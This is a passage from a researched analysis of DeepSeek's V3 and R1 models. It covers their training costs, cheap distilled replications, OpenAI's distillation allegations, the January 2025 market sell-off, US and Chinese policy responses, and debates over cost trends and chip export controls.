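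- people to rewrite and check examples

DeepSeek used outputs from an early model in the R1 series to make V3's final adjustments. The $10,000 it reported for that stage does not include the cost of making the R1-series model.

### What the company spent

In an estimate of DeepSeek's total spending, Patel and colleagues put its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed it had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. There were also orders for many more H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training.

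These are outside estimates, stated with varying confidence. The article uses the word "confident" for the claim that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips, which is much weaker than the $1.6 billion estimate.

The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures can both be right, although some readers took the first as proof that the second was false. The $1.6 billion covers chips bought over several years for many models, for customers and for a hedge fund's trading, and most of those chips would still be useful after R1 was finished. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply the 2.9 million chip-hours for V3 and R1 in about two and a half days, but DeepSeek instead used a small part of its stock for a couple of months.

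The whole R1 programme cost between $5.9 million and the company's total spending. That range is too wide to be very useful, but two rough calculations narrow it a little. At $32,000 per chip, the average implied by the SemiAnalysis estimates, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $65 million to buy. If the whole project used three times as much computing as the final runs, the rule of thumb Cottier applied to GPT-3, computing cost about $18 million, excluding salaries. DeepSeek had around 150 employees, and Patel and colleagues had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising recruits. A newcomer trying to repeat the work should probably have budgeted at least tens of millions of dollars.

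According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure is a better comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million than the billions Anthropic was raising. By that comparison, V3 was several times cheaper, though there was a separate dispute about whether this was more than the normal fall in costs.

### Copying R1

Anyone can download R1. The cost of building a similar model depends on what the developer starts with, and the cheapest way is to train it on R1's answers.

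DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. A copy trained on the 800,000 examples from R1's development scored 72.6% on the AIME competition, while a copy trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of distillation, but its data allow an estimate. The training examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Training the 32-billion-parameter model would have cost less than $10,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI calculated for V3, adjusted for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" might still require stronger base models and more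 reinforcement learning.

Other groups soon published much cheaper projects. The costs below are the developers' own, except for s1, where the figure is its reported chip time priced at DeepSeek's $2 per hour:

| Project | Starting model | Method | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | Learned to search for solutions and check them | Under $30 |
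| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ | 43.3% on AIME 2024 | Under $450 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model | 57% on AIME 2024 | About $14 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | From 28.8% to 43.1% on AIME 2024 | About $4,500 |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 220,000 solutions from R1 | Close to DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter distilled model on mathematics | No total published |

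TinyZero, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, was the most similar to R1-Zero because it had no teacher model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 (25 + 3 × 7). The result showed that the method works on a small scale, but a model that solves this puzzle may not be able to do anything else. A version with half a billion parameters never learned to search for solutions, which fits DeepSeek's experience with weak base models.

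Sky-T1, also from Berkeley, was an attempt to match o1-preview. It came out ten days before R1, so it was not a copy of R1. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released.

The cheapest mathematics project was s1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, and trained the model on worked reasoning for each. They also controlled how long the model reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue when it was about to stop too early. This raised its score on the competition from 50% to 57%. s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%.

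That seven-point gain is uncertain because it amounts to about two of the competition's 30 questions. It is also a gain over o1-preview, which was weaker than the o1 that R1 had matched. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored more than 15 points higher than s1, and R1 scored 79.8%. None of the five projects reproduced R1 as a whole.

All five projects started from a model that someone else had spent a great deal to train. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. The rule that gives 3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, so a $14 project was built on a model that took slightly more computing than V3. Sky-T1, s1 and Open-R1 also used reasoning supplied by a teacher model, and DeepScaleR started from a model already trained on R1's outputs. TinyZero had no teacher model, but it had DeepSeek's published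 recipe.

In early 2025, the price of copying R1 therefore depended on how much a developer could borrow:

- With an open base model and a teacher's answers, anywhere from tens of dollars to about $10,000 bought a weaker model that was good at mathematics.
- With V3-Base, which DeepSeek had also released, and the published method, repeating R1's training would have cost about $294,000 in chip time if everything worked the first time.
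- A developer who wanted its own base model needed about $5.9 million for the final runs, and perhaps three times that with experiments.

A university group or a hobbyist could manage only the first of these, and only if other developers kept releasing strong models. Patel and colleagues also doubted that catching up would stay so easy. Small amounts of computing brought large gains because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and they expected others to take longer to match a new model as developers scaled the method up.

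### Whether R1 had a teacher

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's models more than it admitted. On 29 January 2025, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further and claimed that OpenAI had evidence of distillation (Nolan, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, 2025). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was looking into whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data (Bass and Ghaffary, *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*, 2025).

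Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, a use that OpenAI's terms of service forbid. When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this, it did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check it.

When *Nature*'s referees raised the matter, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3-Base, like most language models, had been trained on internet text that included writing by other AI systems. They wrote in their paper that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which may have taught the base model indirectly. They added that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such material in the last phase of V3's main training.

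This denial is narrower than OpenAI's allegation. "Distilled our models" could also mean using ordinary, non-reasoning answers to teach a model to follow instructions, and DeepSeek has not released the data that would settle the matter.

On reasoning, though, DeepSeek has the better case. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek had little to copy directly. In the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment, reinforcement learning also greatly improved a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any of OpenAI's reasoning models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told *Nature*'s news team, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that he could not be completely sure R1 had not used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work had persuaded him that the method could succeed without them.

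If OpenAI was right, R1's computing bill would not change, but it would be a poor guide to what a follower would pay without a leader's model to learn from. American companies made similar accusations about newer Chinese models in 2026.

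## How markets and governments reacted in 2025

R1's release did not alarm investors at first. DeepSeek's free phone app seems to have changed that when it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store over the weekend of 25 and 26 January 2025. OpenAI reserved its reasoning models for paying customers, and Johnston (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, suggested that many of the app's admirers were comparing it with free chatbots. That comparison would have made DeepSeek look further ahead than it was.

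### The fall in share prices

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). This was the largest one-day loss for any company, exceeding Nvidia's own previous record of $279 billion. Broadcom, another designer of AI chips, also fell 17% and lost $200 billion, as NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported. US shares lost about $1 trillion in total, almost four-fifths of it from Nvidia and Broadcom.

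The selling spread well beyond chip designers. By mid-afternoon, according to McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, the power company Constellation Energy was down 20% and its competitor Vistra more than 25%. Both had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need a great deal of electricity. DeepSeek doesn't sell chips or power, so investors were evidently less worried about losing customers to DeepSeek than about total demand for AI infrastructure. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

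1. DeepSeek had matched o1 with about 2,000 chips and less than $6 million.
2. Frontier models therefore needed far fewer chips than American companies were buying.
3. Those companies would notice this and buy fewer chips.
4. Nvidia, its suppliers and the power companies would earn less than their share prices implied.

The first step is wrong because the cost of the final training run is only part of the cost of the whole programme. Even if it were right, the third step would be doubtful, because a company that can do more with each chip may want more chips.

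Several people immediately argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for computing power. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor advised clients to buy Nvidia shares, expecting the industry to want "more compute, not less". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Such an increase is possible but not guaranteed. R1 cost one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1, so if every customer switched from o1 to R1, total spending would rise only if they bought more than 27 times as many tokens.

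### What the technology companies spent

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day. They fell again in the spring, when new US tariffs hit the whole market, but by June they had returned to their 24 January level. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

Share prices depend on many things, so the companies' spending is a better test of the argument. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by the analyst Charles Fitzgerald, gives the capital spending of the four largest buyers of AI infrastructure in 2025 and its growth since 2024. The plans for 2026 are from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. All figures are in billions of dollars, and rounding means the columns may not add up exactly:

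| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned, as of October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Google | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| All four | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

These sums overstate spending on AI because they include Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's lower count of $359 billion for 2025. Fitzgerald includes equipment that companies acquire through finance leases, which may explain much of the difference. On either count, spending rose steeply. A few days before the sell-off, Meta said it would spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and it spent $72 billion. Microsoft slowed its building and gave up some leases, but Fitzgerald dates that pause to late 2024, before R1.

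The third step was therefore wrong. It is less clear that the Jevons paradox was right, because the companies might have spent just as much without R1. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* found no change in the investment trend and described DeepSeek's savings as one case of a fall in costs across the whole industry. Developers were also adding reasoning, which produces long and expensive answers, to ever larger base models. Spending could have grown for any of these reasons, or because each company feared falling behind the others.

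Investors had also worried that free models would take customers from companies that charge for theirs. The Tufts essay cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Closed models kept about 75% of the usage OpenRouter measured, and Chinese open models gained share mostly from other open models.

By October 2026 investors worried that technology companies were spending too much rather than too little. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that five of these companies were on course to spend up to $828 billion that year, and that fears about the spending had helped to cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day although its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report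 card*. Microsoft's finance chief was still reporting more demand than the company could supply. The investment may still prove to be a mistake, but the people who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected companies to buy fewer chips were wrong.

### Washington's first responses

President Donald Trump spoke about DeepSeek an hour and a half after the stock market closed on 27 January, in his *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he called its release a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also "a positive", because American companies might get the same result without "spending billions and billions". He was assuming that the US lead was no longer secure, and that American companies could replicate DeepSeek's savings as easily as DeepSeek had caught up with them. He did not withdraw his support for Stargate,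 the $500 billion data-centre project he had announced six days earlier.

David Sacks wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke President Joe Biden's order on AI safety. This argument also relied on the US lead being narrow, since safety rules seem a greater disadvantage when a rival is close behind. Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision that had already been made.

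Members of Congress proposed restrictions within days. On 29 January, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American investment in Chinese AI and trade in AI technology with China. Hawley assumed that the United States had a lead and was giving it away. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Neither bill became law in 2025. Texas had already banned the app from state employees' devices, and Australia banned it from federal government devices. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

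Officials banned the app from devices because they were worried that it sent personal data to China. They would have had the same reason to ban a worse or more expensive app, so the bans did not depend on any assumption about the US lead, replication cost or open models. The bans also did little to restrict the model itself, since anyone could still run R1 on a computer that sent nothing to DeepSeek. By mid-February, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity were both offering R1 to their customers.

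On 16 April, the House select committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, altered answers to suit the Chinese government, and had very probably copied American models by unlawful distillation. It also cited reports that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States barred China from buying, and it recommended tighter export controls. The argument rested on the assumption that, if DeepSeek had relied on smuggled chips and answers from OpenAI's models, its low training cost was a poor guide to what an independent follower would pay, and better enforcement could still protect the US lead. The evidence for distillation still came largely from OpenAI.

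### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

The largest policy change concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, in its last week and before R1's release. The rule divided countries into three groups. About 20 close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, around 150 countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none.

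The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. There would be little point in restricting a model's weights if anyone could download a better model. V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, around a thirtieth of the threshold, so the threshold would not have covered R1 even if its weights had been private.

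The rule depended on three assumptions: that the United States was ahead, that frontier AI needed enough chips for limits on them to matter, and that the best models would stay closed. R1 cast doubt on each, but the most common complaint concerned the countries in the middle group, which Atalan of CSIS thought would build their own industries or turn to China.

OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups but move most countries into the top one and remove their limits on computing power. The Trump administration went further. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries in the middle group. The Trump administration was now treating the spread of American chips as a way to keep the US lead, while the Biden administration had mainly seen it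 as a risk to that lead.

The US government changed its policy twice on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The H20 is slow at training but has fast memory, which makes it useful for running reasoning models. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

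Both decisions rested on assumptions about the US lead. The April restriction makes sense if a chip shortage is limiting Chinese developers' ability to run models as well as train them. In March, OpenAI had suggested that the government extend its controls to chips needed for large-scale use of models and for reinforcement learning, two kinds of computing that R1 had made more important. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the July reversal by arguing that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Analysts cited R1 to support both positions.

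### China's reaction

The Chinese government quickly embraced DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and another with President Xi Jinping on 17 February. Three other Chinese developers announced models to rival o1 shortly before the Lunar New Year, and Atalan thought the government had probably coordinated the releases. His only evidence was the timing, and companies have their own reasons to finish a project before a long holiday.

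After the H20 returned to the Chinese market, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. This suggests that the government put independence from American suppliers above getting more computing power as quickly as possible. It also weakens Lutnick's argument, which depended on Chinese developers continuing to buy American chips.

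### The American turn towards open models

On 31 January, within two weeks of R1's release and four days after the market fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not OpenAI's highest priority. He also expected OpenAI to keep making better models, but with a smaller lead than in previous years. In 2023 he had been more confident, calling it "hopeless" for a team with $10 million to compete with OpenAI in training such models.

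On 13 March, OpenAI addressed the American lead in a submission to the White House, which was preparing an AI strategy. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but showed that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called the choice between open and closed models false because the United States needed both. He also suggested that the United States could require countries wanting the freest access to its chips to ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security.

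In his letter, Lehane used the narrowing lead to argue for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI had a commercial interest in both, and Lehane said most of the proposals came from its *Economic Blueprint*, first published a week before R1's release. The letter is therefore better evidence of how useful R1 was in lobbying than of how far OpenAI had revised its plans. OpenAI was not alone in raising China's rapid progress, which Just Security found to be a concern in nearly all the submissions it compared.

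The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needed "leading open models founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

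This passage rested on a new assumption that businesses around the world would build on capable open models whatever the United States did, so those models should be American. The practical measures were modest. The government would help researchers get computing time and encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but developers would still decide whether to release their weights. Under the plan, CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would also examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

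On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, they came with a permissive licence and reasoned nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI had released in April. The larger one could run on a single high-end chip, which R1 could not. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private. OpenAI no longer assumed that American developers would leave open models to others, but it still expected to keep its best work closed.

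Meta, the best-known American developer of open models, was meanwhile becoming more cautious. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 30 July that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. In October, Reflection AI, a much younger American company, raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia and Eric Schmidt to build open models that could compete with DeepSeek's.

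## The dispute over cost trends and export controls in early 2025

Investors and politicians mostly assumed that R1 was a breakthrough in cost. Many specialists disagreed. They thought someone was bound to build a model this good for this little money at about this time, and were more surprised that a Chinese company had done it. Several also rejected the popular conclusion that American chip controls had failed.

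### Whether DeepSeek beat the cost trend

The best evidence for a break in the trend was R1's price. The model came out about five weeks after the version of o1 it matched, at about 4% of the price. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought DeepSeek's training costs were ordinary, still wrote in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* that the company might be ahead in the efficiency of reasoning. Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that American companies had already found some of DeepSeek's improvements and kept them secret, but that others were "genuinely new".

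Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gave the fullest argument that the costs were on trend. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had called for tighter chip controls a few weeks earlier. He published the essay on 29 January and wrote mostly about V3, which he considered the real innovation. He reasoned as follows:

1. Better methods keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given quality. In 2020 Amodei's team put the gain at 1.68-fold a year, and he guessed that it had since risen to about fourfold.
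2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, up to a year before the essay. An equally good model should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much by the time V3 came out.
3. V3 was not as good as Sonnet, especially at real-world programming. Amodei allowed another factor of two for that.
4. The trend therefore predicted a model about eight times cheaper than Sonnet, and V3's $5.6 million was at best in line with that.

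Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 beat this trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. But Amodei also wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and over that period a fourfold yearly fall in cost comes to a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. With the twofold allowance for quality, V3 would then have been ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $25 million to $35 million, which is quite possible. The fourfold rate and the twofold allowance were also guesses, so Amodei's numbers place V3 near the trend but are too rough to establish whether it was ahead or behind.

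Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls fourfold a year. A follower who only keeps up with the field can reach the same capability for $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. At the older rate of 1.68, the follower would still need about $60 million after one year and $35 million after two.

Pilz and Heim reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They assumed that better training methods cut costs by half every eight months, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and then accounted for the falling price of computing. By this estimate, the final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025, and V3 cost nearly twice that. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, however, because V3's performance was close to that of GPT-4o, which was somewhat better than the original GPT-4.

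In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years running policy teams, gave a different reason not to be surprised. In his experience, other companies had matched each of OpenAI's advances within a few years at most, and typically within months. They usually spent much less, because they could use what the whole field had published. He gave no figures, but Cottier's study of GPT-3 supports him. Meta replicated that model 23 months later for about a seventh of the original computing cost, which is also a fall of about 2.8-fold a year.

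The trend Amodei described lowers the cost of the final training run for everyone, including the leader. The latecomers Brundage described can also save on the rest of the programme. Allen worried that American companies could end up paying for research that their competitors use, if frontier AI has the same economics as drug development but no patents that China would respect. A typical new drug costs about $2.4 billion to develop and a tiny fraction of that to copy, so governments grant patents to make the investment worthwhile.

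Amodei was less worried because he expected companies to put their savings into better models. Anthropic, at least, has behaved as he predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### What later measurements say about cost

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a much larger study of falling costs, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). It reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the science test in DeepSeek's comparison with o1, for about 30 cents a question. Less than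 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive. This would give the leader some short-lived reward for going first.

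The 13-fold figure is about the cost of running models, and says little about the cost of training them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a large model, then another $1 million distilling it into a small one that is just as good on some test and ten times cheaper to run. The running cost has fallen tenfold, while the company's training bill has gone up. A rival who wants to build the same capability from scratch can't assume that it will cost a thirteenth as much next year. (Allen's report contains a similar number, 13.8, but that combines growth in computing power with better methods and is not a fall in cost.)

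Other estimates vary enormously:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) also studied running costs, but tried to isolate the part that came from better methods. It looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and removed the fall in hardware prices.
- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality.
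- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, is about training. It looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing.

| Estimate | What is falling | Yearly fall | What $100 becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Training cost | 4-fold | $6.25 |
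| Just Security | Training cost, from better methods alone | 2.8-fold | $12.50 |
| MIRI | Computing needed for training | 60-fold | $0.03 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest running cost for a given score | 13-fold | $0.59 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running cost, from better methods alone | 3-fold | $11 |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | $23 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists together three of these figures that are close to threefold or fourfold. Two concern training and the third concerns running costs, so their similarity does not mean that they independently confirm one another.

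MIRI's figure is so high partly because the training cost of a distilled model excludes the cost of its teacher model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay thought 60-fold was too high for catching up but threefold was too low, which seems reasonable. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

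V3's training cost was roughly on trend by the lower estimates and rather high by MIRI's. R1's price was well ahead of the trend. Even at 75-fold a year, a price falls by a factor of only about 1.5 in five weeks, and R1 was 27 times cheaper per token than o1. Some of that gap was OpenAI's profit margin, and a trend is an average of large and small steps, so one large step doesn't prove that the trend changed. Later data can't settle whether it did, because other companies adopted the methods DeepSeek published, and some of the fall in costs since January 2025 is probably due to DeepSeek itself.

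### Whether the chip controls had failed

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a little over two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek's Disruption*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, took this as proof that cutting-edge AI no longer depended solely on massive computing power and advanced chips. If so, restricting chip sales would achieve much less than Washington had hoped.

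Some people went further and argued that the controls had backfired. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom Allen quotes, thought by limiting China's access to chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND, an American research institute, also thought the restrictions had pushed companies like DeepSeek to make their models cheaper to train and run. Some direct evidence supports this. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Liang Wenfeng decided to work on new model structures because advanced chips were hard to get in China. Many of the resulting techniques also make the most sense on chips with slow links, such as the H800.

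Heim, who also worked at RAND, and Sihao Huang replied in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* that the controls had hardly started, and dated the first real restrictions to October 2023. Allen explains that the 2022 rules set limits on a chip's processing power and on the speed of its links to other chips, but a chip that stayed under one limit could exceed the other. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design such a chip for China. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny fuses that let it switch off faulty parts after manufacture, and it could slow the links on its existing A100 by blowing some of those fuses. It sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

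Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia's sales in China during the year exceeded $9 billion, though this included chips that were little used for AI. The delay allowed DeepSeek to buy H800s lawfully, and Heim and Huang wrote that these performed about as well for its purposes as the H100s sold in America. R1 was therefore a fair test of the original rules, which Allen accepted had largely failed, but a poor test of the tighter ones.

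Saying that a policy has not had time to work can excuse any failure, unless the claim comes with a prediction that could turn out wrong. Heim and Huang expected the controls to have a noticeable effect when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres. Amodei was more specific, writing that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He did not expect smuggling to make up the shortfall, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

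The prediction that China would face a shortage of chips has held up well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls are not the only reason, since American companies have also spent heavily and the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 chip. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That amount falls between what Amodei thought would be easy to hide and what he thought would be hard to hide. These figures support the prediction of a chip shortage, but they do not show that the American lead in models has lengthened.

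Heim and Huang also argued that people should look for the effect of the controls beyond single training runs, which need few chips compared with everything else an AI company does. They estimated that companies typically used 60–80% of their computing power to run finished models, both to serve customers and for other work, such as producing training data for the next model. That was before reasoning models increased the computing power needed for each answer. Experiments need chips as well, and DeepSeek probably learned to be efficient by trial and error on a large cluster, since it had operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s.

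DeepSeek's difficulties fit this account. When millions of people tried its app, the service had outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of computing power was far more likely. But the argument is weaker for open models than for closed ones. Companies such as Microsoft were soon running R1 for their own customers, so people could use the model even if DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve them, although DeepSeek earned nothing from this use.

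Brundage and Allen both answered the claim that scarcity had helped China. In ChinaTalk's *Open sourced frontier models*, an interview from late January, Brundage asked why, if having fewer chips was an advantage, nobody proposed taking them away from American companies. He accepted that the controls had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely, but thought people were confusing an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. Allen made three points:

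- Every leading AI company was already trying to be more efficient, because it saved money. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed.
- The right comparison is with what China would have achieved with unlimited chips. Allen thought it might already have overtaken the United States.
- Nvidia could sell every chip it made. Any chip it sold to China would have come from another customer, most likely an American one.

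Brundage's question is a good reply to the view that DeepSeek was better off with fewer chips, but Zhang's claim was narrower. A company can want more chips and still make discoveries under pressure that it would otherwise have missed, and everyone benefits once it publishes them. Allen thought American companies might benefit most because they had far more chips to use the new methods on. His second point is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened in China without export controls.

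A more serious worry is that the controls will eventually give China its own chip industry. One of ChinaTalk's readers objected that the controls might hold back a small country, but would lead an economy as large as China's to build its own Nvidia. Allen thought China was moving toward this regardless of the controls, because it had ordered government agencies to stop using foreign technology before the United States restricted Huawei's chips in 2020. But he was worried about Huawei. Officials told him that it had used shell companies to get more than two million AI chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for about a million of Huawei's best chips before losses in assembly. DeepSeek had reportedly found that each of these chips delivered about 60% of an H100's performance for running models, but was unattractive for training them.

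In July 2024, Liang told an interviewer that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This was six months before R1, so he was not making excuses for it or playing down its success. He also said that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen attributes this to the H800's limitations, but in the passage that Heim and Huang quote, half of the handicap comes from less efficient use of training data, which better chips would not fix. Liang's remarks are strong evidence that access to chips limited DeepSeek, but they don't show how much further it would have got with more of them.

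### How much of a lead remained

In 2023, Toner and colleagues reported that Chinese models were two or three years behind US models. Estimates of the gap made after R1's release were much shorter, even from people who thought R1's costs were normal and export controls were worthwhile.

Brundage recalled a significant Western lead at the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and put R1 only about two months behind o1. His estimate is shorter than the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1, but it fits DeepSeek's November publication of results from a preview of R1. He concluded that the United States might keep the best models but could not have a monopoly, and that even second place would give China great military and economic power. However, he thought the American lead might grow dramatically if AI began to automate AI research.

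Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months was for V3 and was based on when the companies had trained their models. He thought much of the alarm about American leadership was overstated. Like Patel and colleagues, he expected reasoning models to become harder to match as spending on them rose. He thought strong export controls might even make a temporary lead last.

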